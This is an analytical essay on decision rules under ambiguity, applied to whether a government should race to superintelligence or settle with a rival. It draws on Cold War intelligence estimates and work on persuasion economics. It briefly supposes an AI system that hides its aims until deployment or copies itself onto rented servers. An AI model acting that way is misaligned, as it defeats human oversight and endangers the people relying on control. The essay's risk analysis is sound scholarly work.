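If a government thinks the chance that racing ends in catastrophe is at most 10%, the top of the 5 to 10% range of survey medians, it has no reason to settle even with a rival it trusts completely, because a certain payoff of 0.9 is no better than a 90% chance of 1. If it thinks the chance could be as high as the AI Futures Project's 75%, it settles unless it thinks betrayal could be more than 72% likely. These figures assume that both catastrophes are worth 0.

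### A different prior for each option

The government judges racing by Prior A and settlement by Prior B, so it compares two dangers that do not appear together in any one prior in its set.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, point to the same feature in a choice between two bets on a coloured ball. A maxmin chooser assumes that the ball is probably red when considering one bet and certainly black when considering the other, as if playing against an opponent who sets the odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein doubt that a set of priors used this way should be called "beliefs". They object mainly to what happens when the chooser learns something new, but they also explain why the pessimism seems natural.

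Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that it is sensible to suspect the odds in everyday life, because people who offer a bet or sell a used car often know more than the other side. In their view, subjects in Ellsberg's experiments mistakenly carry this suspicion over to an urn that nobody is manipulating. They cite an experiment by the economist Yoram Halevy in which 95% of the subjects who couldn't combine the probabilities of a two-stage lottery avoided ambiguity, while 96% of those who could were indifferent to it. This is good evidence that aversion to ambiguous urns often goes with weak probability skills, but it is much weaker evidence about governments, which do face opponents.

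The explanation would treat the two dangers of the AI race differently. A rival chooses whether to cheat, so suspicion of it is reasonable, but no opponent sets the odds of a misalignment accident. A government that used the averaged prior for racing, with its 25% chance of catastrophe, but stayed pessimistic about betrayal would race, because racing would score 0.75 and settling 0.63. However, an AI system that hid its aims until deployment would also be an opponent, which would again give the government a reason to assume the worst about racing.

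The complaint about using two priors also has a partial answer, at least when there are only two options. If settling has the higher score, it must also be better than racing under the prior that is worst for racing. In the example, that is Prior A, under which racing is worth 0.60. Settling is worth at least 0.63 under every admissible prior, and 0.81 under Prior A. So the chosen option is always better under at least one admissible prior.

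Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, calls worst-case methods "appealing shortcut approximations" and denies that they improve on ordinary expected utility. Anyone who agrees can ask which single prior would lead to the same choice as the worst-case rule. A government that averaged Priors A and B would settle only if it gave Prior A a weight of more than 9/16. It would then put the chance of catastrophe above about 27% under racing and below about 19% under settlement. If it finds those probabilities unbelievable, it has a reason to distrust its maxmin verdict.

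### When new information arrives

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main example uses an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on "red or yellow" has a known two-thirds chance of winning, while a bet on "black or yellow" might have only a one-third chance. A maxmin chooser plans to take the first bet. Suppose the chooser then learns that the ball isn't yellow. The chance of black is now at least one third, but the chance of red could be zero, so the chooser switches to the second bet. A chooser who foresees this may prefer not to be told anything about the ball.

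Inspections could have the same effect on a settlement. Suppose inspectors will report whether the rival's known AI sites are busy or quiet. Busy sites are a sign of cheating under Prior B, while under Prior A quiet sites are, because the rival may have moved the work somewhere secret.

| | Chance that sites are busy | Chance of betrayal if busy | Chance of betrayal if quiet | Overall chance of betrayal |
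|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior A | 75% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Prior B | 50% | 50% | 10% | 30% |

The overall chances are the ones from the two-prior example, so before the report the government prefers settling, by 0.63 to 0.60. The lowest value of settling falls to 0.45 if the sites turn out to be busy and to 0.54 if they turn out to be quiet. Assuming the report reveals nothing about the danger of racing, racing is still worth 0.60, so the government races whatever the inspectors find. A government that foresaw this would prefer a settlement without inspections. This reversal can't happen with a single prior, because an option that is better after either report is also better beforehand.

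To avoid such reversals, the economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff let people stick to their original plan by discarding the priors that would upset it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this a distortion of belief, and it does look dangerous here. If a government had planned to settle if the sites were busy, and then found them busy, it would have to discard the prior under which busy sites are a warning.

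Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead require the set of priors to include combinations of its members. One combines Prior A's chance that the sites are busy with Prior B's chance of betrayal after each report, which makes the overall chance of betrayal 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10%, or 40%. The lowest value of settling is then at most 0.54 from the start, so the government never plans to settle and has nothing to reverse. This remedy makes the government consistent, but it adds a prior that changes the verdict.

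The published version of the critique, *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), drew several replies. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi argues that anyone who takes ambiguity seriously must give up at least one of three things: complete freedom in their attitude to ambiguity, always carrying out their plans, or always ignoring paths not taken. On this view, someone who avoids information isn't being irrational, because being able to commit to a plan is sometimes worth more than the information. Siniscalchi says that if Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this result embarrassing, that reflects their own preference.

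A government could commit itself by signing a settlement with heavy penalties for leaving. The penalties would discourage it from overreacting to each inspection, but they would also hold it to the deal if inspectors found real cheating.

Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, replies that many of the key arguments don't apply to quite a few of the newer models of ambiguity. That may defend the field, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use maxmin expected utility itself. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics that models of this kind have not explained why avoiding ambiguity is rational, but blames the decision rule rather than the use of a set of priors. Nehring starts from the unanimity rule, which causes no such reversals when each prior is updated separately, but which leaves racing and settling unranked. For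 such cases, Nehring's own method would have the government toss a fair coin.

### Mixing a best estimate with complete doubt

So far the set has contained two hand-picked priors and their averages. A more systematic approach starts with a reference prior and adds others around it. One simple version, which statisticians call contamination, assumes that the reference prior is right with a weight of $1-e$ and that with a weight of $e$ anything could happen. Every prior in the set then has the form

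$$p = (1-e)\,p_{ref} + e\,q$$

where $q$ can be any prior at all. The expected utility of an option is $(1-e)$ times its value under the reference prior plus $e$ times its value under $q$. To find the lowest value, choose the $q$ that makes the option's worst outcome certain:

$$V(a) = (1-e)\,E_{ref}[u(a)] + e \times worst(a)$$

If racing and settling have equally bad worst outcomes, the last term is the same for both and cancels when they are compared:

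$$V(race) - V(settle) = (1-e)\,\big(E_{ref}[u(race)] - E_{ref}[u(settle)]\big)$$

More doubt (a higher $e$) makes both options look worse and brings them closer together, but as long as $e$ is below 1, they keep the order they have under the reference prior. At $e = 1$ the rule becomes maximin and the options tie, which is why Nehama considers maximin too coarse.

If a reference prior gives a 20% chance of catastrophe under racing and 15% under settlement, racing is worth 0.80 and settlement is worth 0.85 × 0.9, or 0.765. If both catastrophes are worth 0, racing wins at every $e$ below 1. With an $e$ of 50%, for example, racing is worth 0.40 and settling about 0.38. In this case, a government that heavily doubts its estimates and applies a cautious rule will still race, just as it would have if it had trusted the estimates and maximized expected value.

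The result changes if betrayal is worth 0.1 and is the worst that settlement can bring. The reference value of settlement rises to 0.78, still below racing's 0.80, but more doubt now hurts racing more. The government settles if

$$0.78\,(1-e) + 0.1\,e > 0.80\,(1-e)$$

which holds once $e$ is greater than one sixth.

The verdict depends heavily on the condition that betrayal is the *worst* result of settling. Suppose the government accepts that a rival who breaks the deal could lose control of its AI and kill everyone, an outcome worth 0. This becomes the worst outcome of settling, even if the reference prior gives it no chance. The 0.1 then disappears from the last term, and racing again wins at every $e$ below 1. So under contamination, the verdict can change just because someone lists an outcome as possible.

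### Sets defined by distance from a reference prior

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought a different approach from control engineering into macroeconomics. They assume that the reference model is a useful approximation and guard against other models that are close to it. The usual measure of closeness is relative entropy. For an event with a probability of $p$ under the reference prior and $q$ under another prior, the other prior can be in the set only if

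$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le \eta$$

The left side is zero when the two probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The radius $\eta$ limits how far apart they can be. Unlike contamination, a small radius excludes priors that make an event certain when the reference prior gives it a low probability.

The table gives the results for the same reference prior, with both catastrophes worth 0. The last column shows the results if a kept settlement were worth as much as a safe win.

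| Radius | Upper probability: racing | Upper probability: settlement | Value of racing | Value of settling (0.9 if kept) | Value of settling (1 if kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 15% | 0.800 | 0.765 | 0.850 |
| 0.05 | 33.5% | 27.3% | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.727 |
| 0.10 | 39.5% | 32.9% | 0.605 | 0.604 | 0.671 |
| 0.15 | 44.2% | 37.4% | 0.558 | 0.564 | 0.626 |

If success is equally valuable under both options, using the same radius for both preserves their ranking under the reference prior. Racing is more likely than settling to end in catastrophe under that prior, so it also has the higher upper probability of catastrophe. Settling therefore ranks higher at every radius shown, and at any other radius that keeps the upper probability of catastrophe below one.

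With the usual 0.9, racing wins at first, but settling overtakes it at a radius of about 0.11. Contamination never produced this reversal, although the reference prior and the payoffs were the same. When the upper probability for racing reaches 40%, the one for settlement is about 36% under contamination, well above the flip point of one third, but about 33.4% under a relative-entropy set, almost exactly at the flip point. Two governments with the same best estimate and much the same amount of caution could therefore make opposite choices because their economists use different formulas.

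A government may also trust one of its estimates more than the other. Suppose it uses a radius of 0.10 for racing and 0.05 for settlement, because states have broken treaties before but nobody has built a superintelligence. It then settles, by 0.654 to 0.605. If it doubts its estimate of betrayal more, because a rival can hide its plans, it might swap the two radii, and it then races, by 0.665 to 0.604. Both arguments are reasonable, and the verdict probably depends more on which danger people understand less well than on the total amount of doubt.

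A distance from the reference prior can also represent different kinds of doubt. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* separates uncertainty about priors from the concern that the model itself may be wrong. A government might be unsure whether the model should put the chance of betrayal at 15% or 30%, or it might suspect that the model omits a possible outcome, such as losing the race safely. A larger radius changes the probabilities of listed outcomes, but it can't add one that the model omits.

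### Can data or experts draw the set?

Someone still has to choose $e$, the radius or the individual priors. Critics who go back to a single prior would have to choose that too. Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that standard Bayesian methods don't explain how people should form beliefs or what makes beliefs reasonable. According to a survey by Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), Ellsberg tied ambiguity to the amount, type, reliability and consistency of the information people have. That suggests letting the evidence determine the size of the set of priors.

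A government could also use data to set the range, by admitting every probability that a standard statistical test doesn't reject. This range is called a confidence region. For betrayal, the two treaties discussed earlier contain one clear breach, by the Soviet Union, and one disputed accusation. If we count this as one breach in two treaties, a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of betrayal runs from about 1% to 99%. To be 95% confident that the chance is below one third, a government would need to see eight comparable settlements with no breach, or thirteen with one. It's also hard to say which settlements are comparable, since a government may learn little about an AI treaty from one on missiles or germs.

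The data on racing are even worse. Nobody has completed a race to superintelligence, so the interval for the probability of catastrophe runs from 0 to 100%. The set of priors then includes one that makes catastrophe certain, and if the interval for betrayal is just as wide, maxmin expected utility reduces to maximin.

Detection-error probabilities, which Hansen and Sargent use to choose a radius, have the same problem. They are meant to limit concern to models that a statistician could easily confuse with the reference model. The statistician picks whichever of the two models fits the available data better, and the detection-error probability is how often that choice would be wrong. If it is very low, the alternative would already have been detectable in the data, so there is little need to guard against it. Researchers commonly choose the radius so that the worst model still has an error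 rate of around 10 or 20%.

A statistician deciding whether the danger of racing is 20% or 39.5% would choose the wrong one only 10% of the time after about 35 completed races, but about 40% of the time after one. Before any race, the error rate is 50% for every pair of estimates, the same as guessing, so the method can't exclude any of them. The method is also poorly suited to this problem, because macroeconomists have decades of quarterly data, while a government that loses control of a superintelligence may not get a second observation.

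Safety tests, accidents with current AI and past arms agreements can inform estimates of the chance of catastrophe. But any model that connects this evidence to catastrophe requires an assumption about how the danger grows as AI becomes more capable, and that assumption is a large part of what people disagree about.

The remaining option is to base the priors on expert opinion. An average of the experts' estimates is a good candidate for the reference prior, but it hides their disagreement. Admitting every expert's estimate as a prior keeps the disagreement but lets the most pessimistic expert decide the verdict. Suppose 95 of 100 experts put the chance of betrayal at 30% and five put it at 40%, while the upper probability for racing is still 40%. The average is 30.5%. A maxmin chooser who admits all 100 estimates will race, because the worst-case value is 0.60 for racing and 0.54 for settling,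 but one who leaves out the five highest estimates will settle. Inviting more experts makes an extreme answer more likely, so the size of the panel can also affect the result. A rule that drops the highest and lowest estimates would help, but then the verdict may depend on whether it drops 4% or 5% from each end.

Admitting only the experts who know most would be better. Al-Najjar and Weinstein quote the mathematician Émile Borel, who suggested calling a probability true if all the best-informed people share it. The best-informed people disagree about the dangers of AI. Al-Najjar and Weinstein add that no test can establish whether a single forecaster knows the true probabilities, but a test can reveal which of two forecasters knows more. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, forecasters have to be tested on other questions, such as next year's AI incidents. Someone who is good at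 those may have no special insight into superintelligence.

Nehring regards the set of priors as a description of people's judgement and doesn't expect data to determine it. People's hunches and common sense usually rule out far more than the evidence strictly does, which avoids the useless range of 1% to 99%. But relying on judgement makes the sharp flip at one third harder to defend, because, as Nehring admits, priors are reasonable to varying degrees and no clear line separates the admissible ones from the rest. A government may find a 30% chance of betrayal quite believable and a 35% chance somewhat less so. Maxmin expected utility forces it to treat the 35% as either fully relevant or irrelevant. Rules based on ranked levels of confidence are meant to avoid this problem.

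Nehring also suggests that people may decide which priors to include by looking at the choices that would follow, and many probably would do so in practice. But if a government shrinks its set of priors until the rule recommends settling, that recommendation isn't an independent reason to settle. Nehring also points out that choices don't reveal the set. Someone who gives some weight to the best case as well as the worst can make the same choices with a larger set of priors, so an outsider can't tell from a government's cautious policy how uncertain it is.

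### Possibilities that nobody has listed

All these methods assume that the government knows what could happen. Grossi (2025) questions this in *What are the odds*, a commentary on a paper by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. That paper lists four ways humanity could survive AI. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals might be harmless, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

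The chance of doom depends on how the safeguards are related. Grossi notes that some methods of overseeing AI would use AI, and so would work only if that AI was safe. This raises the chance of doom to about 9.4%, and Grossi's similar point about bans raises it to 10.4%. These changes come from a closer look at the list, not from new evidence about AI.

The list may also be incomplete. Grossi calls this state-space uncertainty, and considers the usual remedy of adding a catch-all for survival stories that nobody has thought of. If the catch-all has a 50% chance of failing, it halves the chance of doom to about 3.1%. If it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the chance of doom drops to about 0.4%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or even a range, and that the same is probably true of the chance of doom. If that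 is right, replacing a single prior with a set of priors doesn't solve the problem, because the ends of the resulting interval are just as arbitrary as a single number.

Contamination offers a limited way around this. Someone could use the weight $e$ to stand for everything they haven't thought of. If racing and settling have the same worst outcome and equal weight on the unknown, the size of $e$ doesn't affect the ranking. But one option may have more unknown possibilities than the other. Contamination also treats every unknown as a disaster, whereas Grossi's catch-all consists of ways to survive.

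Grossi also discusses option uncertainty, or not knowing what an option will lead to. Attempts to ban powerful AI could backfire if research funding dries up but someone builds the system anyway, because people might then have only outdated methods for controlling it. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where accidents arguably reduced research funding and left the world with older, less safe reactors. A settlement that kept safety research going would carry less of this risk than a ban on all research, but the risk would remain if the deal collapsed suddenly.

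This matters to a maxmin chooser because a failed settlement could raise the chance of a misalignment catastrophe as well as the chance of subjugation. Suppose it adds five percentage points to the 30% chance of catastrophe under Prior B in the two-prior example. The value of settlement then falls from 0.63 to 0.585, and the government races. If better safety research during the settlement instead lowered the 30% chance by five points, the value of settlement would rise to 0.675.

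The list of options can be incomplete too. Adding a third option, such as slowing down without a full settlement, wouldn't change the order of racing and settling under maxmin expected utility, because each option's score doesn't depend on the others. But the third option would beat both if its lowest expected utility exceeded 0.63, and a government that had considered only racing and settling would miss it.

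## How interested parties can manipulate the set of priors

A government rarely draws up its set of priors alone. It relies on intelligence agencies, AI companies, think tanks and campaigners, and many of them care which option wins. If the government uses maxmin expected utility, an adviser who wants to change its decision doesn't have to show that a danger is likely. It is enough to get one more prior admitted. (The calculations about racing and settling in this section are again new.)

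### What one added prior can do

Suppose an advocate of racing proposes a Prior C, under which the chance of catastrophe is 10% with racing and 40% with settlement.

| | Prior A | Prior B | Prior C | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Settlement | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Adding Prior C reduces the lowest value of settlement from 0.63 to 0.54, so the government races. Once Prior C is in the set, it counts as much as the other two, even if most advisers find it far-fetched.

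Someone who maximises expected utility would react much less. With equal weights on A and B, they already prefer racing, by 0.75 to 0.72. If they give Prior C a weight of 5% and scale down the other two, racing rises to 0.7575 and settlement falls to 0.711. Someone who gives Prior A a weight of two thirds and Prior B one third would settle, by 0.75 to 0.70, and Prior C would change that decision only with a weight above about 12%. Advocates can manipulate expected utility too, by arguing for larger weights, and a small weight is enough to change the decision if the options are nearly level. Otherwise, because a small weight has a small effect, an advocate with a weak case has to argue for a larger one.

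Advocates of settling can respond by adding a prior with a 50% chance of catastrophe under racing. This lowers racing's worst-case value to 0.50, and the government settles again. Advocates of racing then need a prior with a chance of betrayal above 44% to reverse the decision. If nobody limits the priors that advisers can add, the set will end up containing one that makes a misalignment catastrophe certain and another that makes betrayal certain. The two options then tie, and the rule gives the government no guidance.

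### Other moves open to both sides

Advocates can also get a prior excluded. Someone who favours racing could call Prior A alarmist, since its 40% figure is far above the survey medians. Excluding it raises the lowest value of racing from 0.60 to 0.90. Someone who favours settlement could call Prior B paranoid, arguing that inspectors would catch a cheat. If Prior B is excluded instead, settlement wins by 0.81 to 0.60. Outsiders are probably less likely to notice an excluded prior than an added one, because the final analysis need not mention the priors it leaves out.

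A subtler method is to split a danger into parts and add up the highest estimates for each. Dividing betrayal into a secret project, a stolen model and an open breach changes nothing if the probabilities still add up to the same total. But suppose advisers estimate each part separately, and the highest credible figure for each is 12%. The sum is 36%, which is above the flip point of one third, even if nobody who estimated betrayal as a whole went above 30%. Adding the figures is legitimate only if a single admissible prior gives all three parts their highest probability at once. An advocate of settlement could do the same with the five catastrophic risks of racing that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, where estimates of 10% each would add up to 50%.

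Advocates can also hide differences in value by merging outcomes. Suppose that ten percentage points of what Prior A treats as safe wins are really safe defeats worth 0.2, so that the lowest value of racing is 0.52. With Prior C in the set, settlement wins by 0.54 to 0.52. If an advocate of racing groups safe wins and safe defeats as "no catastrophe" and values them all at 1, racing returns to 0.60 and wins. An advocate of settlement can likewise remove accidents that happen under restraint from the calculation by counting them as part of "a kept settlement".

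Finally, an interested party can describe one danger in more detail. Each added detail makes a story less probable, because a general statement such as "the rival cheats" covers that story and all the others. But a story about a rival running stockpiled chips in a mountain tunnel may seem more believable than "the rival cheats", and a story about an AI system copying itself onto rented servers more believable than "the developers lose control". Sunstein's point that people notice the dangers that come to mind easily helps explain why. If a vivid briefing leads an official to raise the highest admissible chance of betrayal from 30% to 35%, the government races.

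### The missile gap

American analysts leaned towards the worst case when estimating Soviet forces during the Cold War. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, they thought that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean spending too much on defence.

In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when they actually had four. Air Force intelligence gave higher estimates than the other agencies, and in December 1960 it predicted up to 950 missiles by mid-1964, when the real number was 209. Army and Navy intelligence consistently gave lower estimates, which were closer to the truth.

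The CIA and the military services disagreed partly because they read the same evidence differently. When the Soviet Union stopped testing its long-range missile for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the Air Force took this as a sign that the missile worked and was being deployed. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly thought the missile had unsolved problems. Satellite photographs settled the matter in 1961.

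The Air Force stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, and so did John F. Kennedy, who used the "missile gap" against the Eisenhower administration in the 1960 election campaign. But the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* finds it hard to reach firm conclusions about their motives. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the missile estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", and Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, argues that Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force while the uncertainty lasted. Because the range of defensible estimates was wide, each party could sincerely choose the one that suited it.

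According to the Arms Control Association, the public debate also compared the number of missiles the United States planned to build with the agencies' projections of how many the Soviet Union could deploy, rather than how many it probably would. The Defense Department started giving Congress probable figures only in January 1960.

The same mistake could decide the choice between racing and settling. In the table, the "likely" chances of catastrophe are averages across Priors A and B (25% for racing and 20% for settlement), and the "possible" chances are the upper probabilities (40% and 30%).

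| Figures used | Racing | Settlement | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely for both | 0.75 | 0.72 | Race |
| Possible for both | 0.60 | 0.63 | Settle |
| Likely for racing, possible for settlement | 0.75 | 0.63 | Race |
| Possible for racing, likely for settlement | 0.60 | 0.72 | Settle |

An advocate who mixes the two kinds of figure makes a close decision look easy, because the margin comes out at 0.12, four times what a fair comparison gives.

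Rivals can also make a decision maker's worst case look worse. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the important thing was that Americans believed in Soviet power. An AI developer or government that exaggerates its progress to look strong could likewise push a cautious opponent into racing.

Garthoff also finds a flaw in the comparison with insurance. Analysts almost always treated Soviet plans as fixed, although the Soviet Union was partly reacting to the United States. Buying too much fire insurance doesn't make a fire more likely, but a government that races because it assumes its rival will cheat may well convince the rival to race.

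High estimates are not always inflated. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) pointed out that after the missile gap, which lasted about three years, the United States underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer. By Garthoff's figures, the Soviet Union reached the 1,450 missiles that the Air Force had predicted for 1966, but only in 1971. Rejecting every alarming estimate because of the missile gap would therefore have been a new mistake.

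### Team B

In the mid-1970s, a board of outside advisers to President Gerald Ford came to believe that the official estimates were now too low. At the board's urging, CIA director George Bush let three panels of outside experts, together known as Team B, examine the same data in 1976. Two panels studied technical questions, and the third studied Soviet objectives.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) supports the idea of outside review but criticises how it was done. The technical panels exchanged arguments with the government's analysts and made useful contributions. The panel on Soviet objectives represented only part of the range of expert opinion, so its conclusion was "predetermined". It also spent much of its effort criticising old estimates when it was supposed to produce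 new ones. The intelligence agencies sent relatively junior specialists to argue with the panel's prominent members. Garbled, one-sided details then leaked to the press.

Senator Gary Hart went further in a separate statement, saying he thought the exercise was a cover for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker and that one of its apparent goals was a worst-case analysis. He saw value in such analysis but did not want it to replace a judgement of what was likely.

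The committee did not judge whose estimates were right, and later assessments differ. A declassified CIA review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, supports much of Team B's criticism but calls its charge that the agencies had consistently underestimated Soviet intentions "far too simplistic". A harsher commentary in War on the Rocks accuses Team B of peddling a myth. Some of the alarming claims of that time were about what the Soviet Union could do in theory. In the late 1970s, many Americans assumed that it would soon be able to destroy about 90% of their land-based long-range missiles with as few as 210 of its own. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) disputes that danger.

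Team B is the closer parallel to adding a prior. The board doubted the existing range of estimates, and a panel chosen from one side then supplied a more pessimistic estimate. The panel may have been sincere, and some of its criticism was correct. The selection was still a problem, because nobody asked a panel with the opposite outlook, which might have found equally good reasons for a reassuring estimate.

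### Claims about China and about extinction

Both sides of the AI debate have drawn attention to the worst case that supports their position in 2025 and 2026. The American Enterprise Institute, for example, cited Alibaba's roadmap against a ban on superintelligence. The roadmap is good evidence that a Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, although companies also have commercial reasons to announce ambitious plans. The case against settlement, however, depends on how likely China is to break an agreement with inspections, and the roadmap is weak evidence about that.

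The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence measured what Americans wanted, not how likely a catastrophe is. A government could accept both organisations' facts and still not know whether to admit Prior A or Prior C to the set.

People on both sides may also gain from their warnings. An AI company that warns about China may escape some regulation, and an official who does so may win a larger budget. Campaigners who warn about extinction may attract donations and attention. Even Amodei, whose call for a slower pace seems to go against his company's interest, might benefit, because a general slowdown could protect a leading company from competitors. These incentives don't make the warnings false, but they are a reason to ask for the evidence behind any proposed prior.

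Vague rules make self-serving claims easier. In *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, Stone (2001) reports a concern that governments could describe border controls as health precautions when their real purpose is to protect domestic producers. A government that likes the prospect of AI supremacy could similarly present racing as a precaution against betrayal, and one that is behind could present settlement as a precaution against extinction when it mainly wants the leader to stop.

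### Persuading someone who uses maxmin

Economists have studied how far someone can exploit a listener who dislikes ambiguity. Most of this work builds on a 2011 model by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in which a sender chooses a test, commits to reporting the result, and hopes it will change what a receiver does. The receiver knows how the test works and updates a single prior correctly.

In *Ambiguous Persuasion*, Beauchêne, Li and Li (2018) let the sender choose a test whose meaning is uncertain. In their example, a drug company wants a doctor to prescribe its expensive brand instead of a cheap generic. The brand always works, but the generic may not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an effective treatment is worth 1, an ineffective one is worth 0, the brand costs 0.4, and the generic has a 20% chance of being ineffective. The generic is then worth 0.8 on average and the brand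 0.6, so the doctor prescribes the generic.

With an ordinary test, the company can win half the time. It designs a test that always reports "ineffective" if the generic doesn't work, and reports "ineffective" 37.5% of the time if the generic works. Half of all results are then "ineffective", and after such a result there is a 40% chance that the generic doesn't work. That chance is just high enough to make the doctor indifferent, and by assumption an indifferent doctor does what the company wants.

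With an ambiguous test, the company gets its brand prescribed every time. The test's report is always true on one reading and always false on the other, and the doctor doesn't know which reading is correct. If the doctor applies each reading separately, any report replaces the single 20% estimate of the chance that the generic is ineffective with two estimates, 0 and 100%. A doctor who follows maxmin then values the generic at 0 and prescribes the brand, even though the report gave no usable information.

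The same trick could work on a government. Suppose it has single estimates of 40% for a catastrophe under racing and 20% for betrayal under settlement. Settlement has a value of 0.72 and racing 0.60, so the government settles. An adviser then supplies intelligence that could mean either that the rival is certainly cheating or that it is certainly complying, and the government cannot tell which. The lowest value of settlement falls to 0, so the government races. An advocate of settlement could reduce the lowest value of racing in the same way, with a safety test that nobody knows how to interpret.

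The trick works only if the receiver decides after the report arrives. Xiaoyu Cheng's later paper with the same main title, *Ambiguous Persuasion* (2020), proves that the sender gains nothing from ambiguity if both sides use maxmin expected utility and the receiver is dynamically consistent, meaning that it chooses the best plan in advance and keeps to it. In the drug example, a doctor who plans to prescribe the generic whatever the report says can expect 0.8 on both readings, and so has no reason to switch. The government can similarly plan to ignore the unreadable intelligence, since settling regardless is worth 0.72 on both readings.

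That result assumes that everyone starts with a single prior. *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity* (Cheng, 2025) extends it to a receiver who starts with a set of priors, but only when there are two states of the world and two actions. The example has two actions, racing and settling, but more than two states, because a misalignment catastrophe and betrayal may each happen or not. The model also keeps the set of priors fixed. A government that keeps to its plans may therefore be safe from some vague evidence, but the theorem does not protect it from someone who adds Prior C.

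*Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024) finds that when the parties are less pessimistic than maxmin implies, a sender can gain from ambiguity even if the receiver is dynamically consistent, but never if the receiver has only two actions. In the paper's example, a banking regulator steers an investor who has three choices by leaving some doubt about how informative a stress test is. The investor can gain too, so deliberate vagueness doesn't always harm the person it influences. But a government that considers partial restraint as a third option, besides racing and settling, loses the guarantee that a sender can't gain from ambiguity.

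In these models, the sender can design whatever test would be most persuasive but must commit to it before seeing any results. A real lobbyist may have fewer tests to choose from but can look at the results first and publish only the helpful ones.

### Safeguards

A government can make manipulation harder by setting the rule for admitting priors before anyone calculates which option wins. It might require a written account of how the catastrophe would happen, evidence for each step, and support from a minimum share of a panel it has already chosen. It could also decide in advance how to interpret inspections and safety tests, which would prevent the trick in the drug example. Advocates will then try to influence the admission rule itself. A demand for historical precedent, for instance, would favour racing. The rule also has to allow for new evidence, such as the satellite photographs of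 1961. Reviews on fixed dates would probably be better than reopening the question whenever someone presents an alarming scenario.

The government should apply the same test to both dangers. If it admits an estimate of the chance of betrayal that only 5% of its experts hold, it should also admit an estimate of the chance of misalignment that equally few hold. Stone describes a similar requirement in world trade rules, under which a country may choose how much protection it wants from risky imports as long as it applies a comparable standard to its own products. Using the same test would stop people from comparing a possible betrayal with a likely accident. It can't remove all bias, because the evidence on the two dangers is so different. Experts on treaties and experts on AI may also mean different things when they call a scenario plausible.

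Adversarial review should be designed more carefully than the Team B exercise was. The Senate committee recommended broadly representative panels and estimates that openly state their assumptions, evidence and disagreements. One panel could challenge the estimates of misalignment risk from racing and another the estimates of betrayal risk from settling, with equally senior people defending them. The panels should be able to recommend removing priors as well as adding them, because a panel that can only add priors will tend to make the set more pessimistic each time it meets, even if all its members are honest.

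The government should also publish its best estimate next to the worst case. American environmental regulators once relied heavily on worst-case analysis but later abandoned it. Stone's explanation is that anyone who gives the worst case heavy weight should at least justify rejecting the best credible information. In the two-prior example, readers would then see that the best estimate and the worst case favour different options.

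The easiest safeguard is to publish the flip point. In the example, the government would announce that it will settle as long as the highest admissible chance of betrayal is below one third, given a 40% upper probability of catastrophe under racing. If someone then proposes a prior with a 35% or 40% chance of betrayal, people can see that it would change the decision and examine it more closely than one that wouldn't. The rival would also learn how much reassurance it has to offer. But advocates would know which number to aim for, so the government should stop admitting priors before it works out the flip point.

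## Proposed tie-breakers and what each one assumes

Even a government that keeps lobbyists away from its set of priors may face a tie under maximin, or a margin of only 0.03 under maxmin expected utility. Decision theorists have proposed many other rules, and these often disagree. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several of them on one numerical example to bring out the differences. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes it as disturbing that such rules can give opposite results, and turns to axioms for help in choosing between them. Each rule also requires a judgement that the government would not otherwise have had to make. (The rules come from published work, but the calculations that apply them to racing and settling are new.)

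### Comparing the next-worst outcomes

Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, starts like maximin. If the worst outcomes tie, the decision maker compares the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on until two differ.

To use the rule, a government needs a list of possible states of the world. Suppose it doesn't know whether racing would end in a misalignment catastrophe or whether its rival would betray a settlement. That gives four states:

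| | Neither danger is real | Racing would go wrong | The rival would cheat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Settlement | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

From worst to best, racing yields 0, 0, 1, 1 and settling yields 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9. The first difference is in third place, where 1 is higher than 0.9, so the government races.

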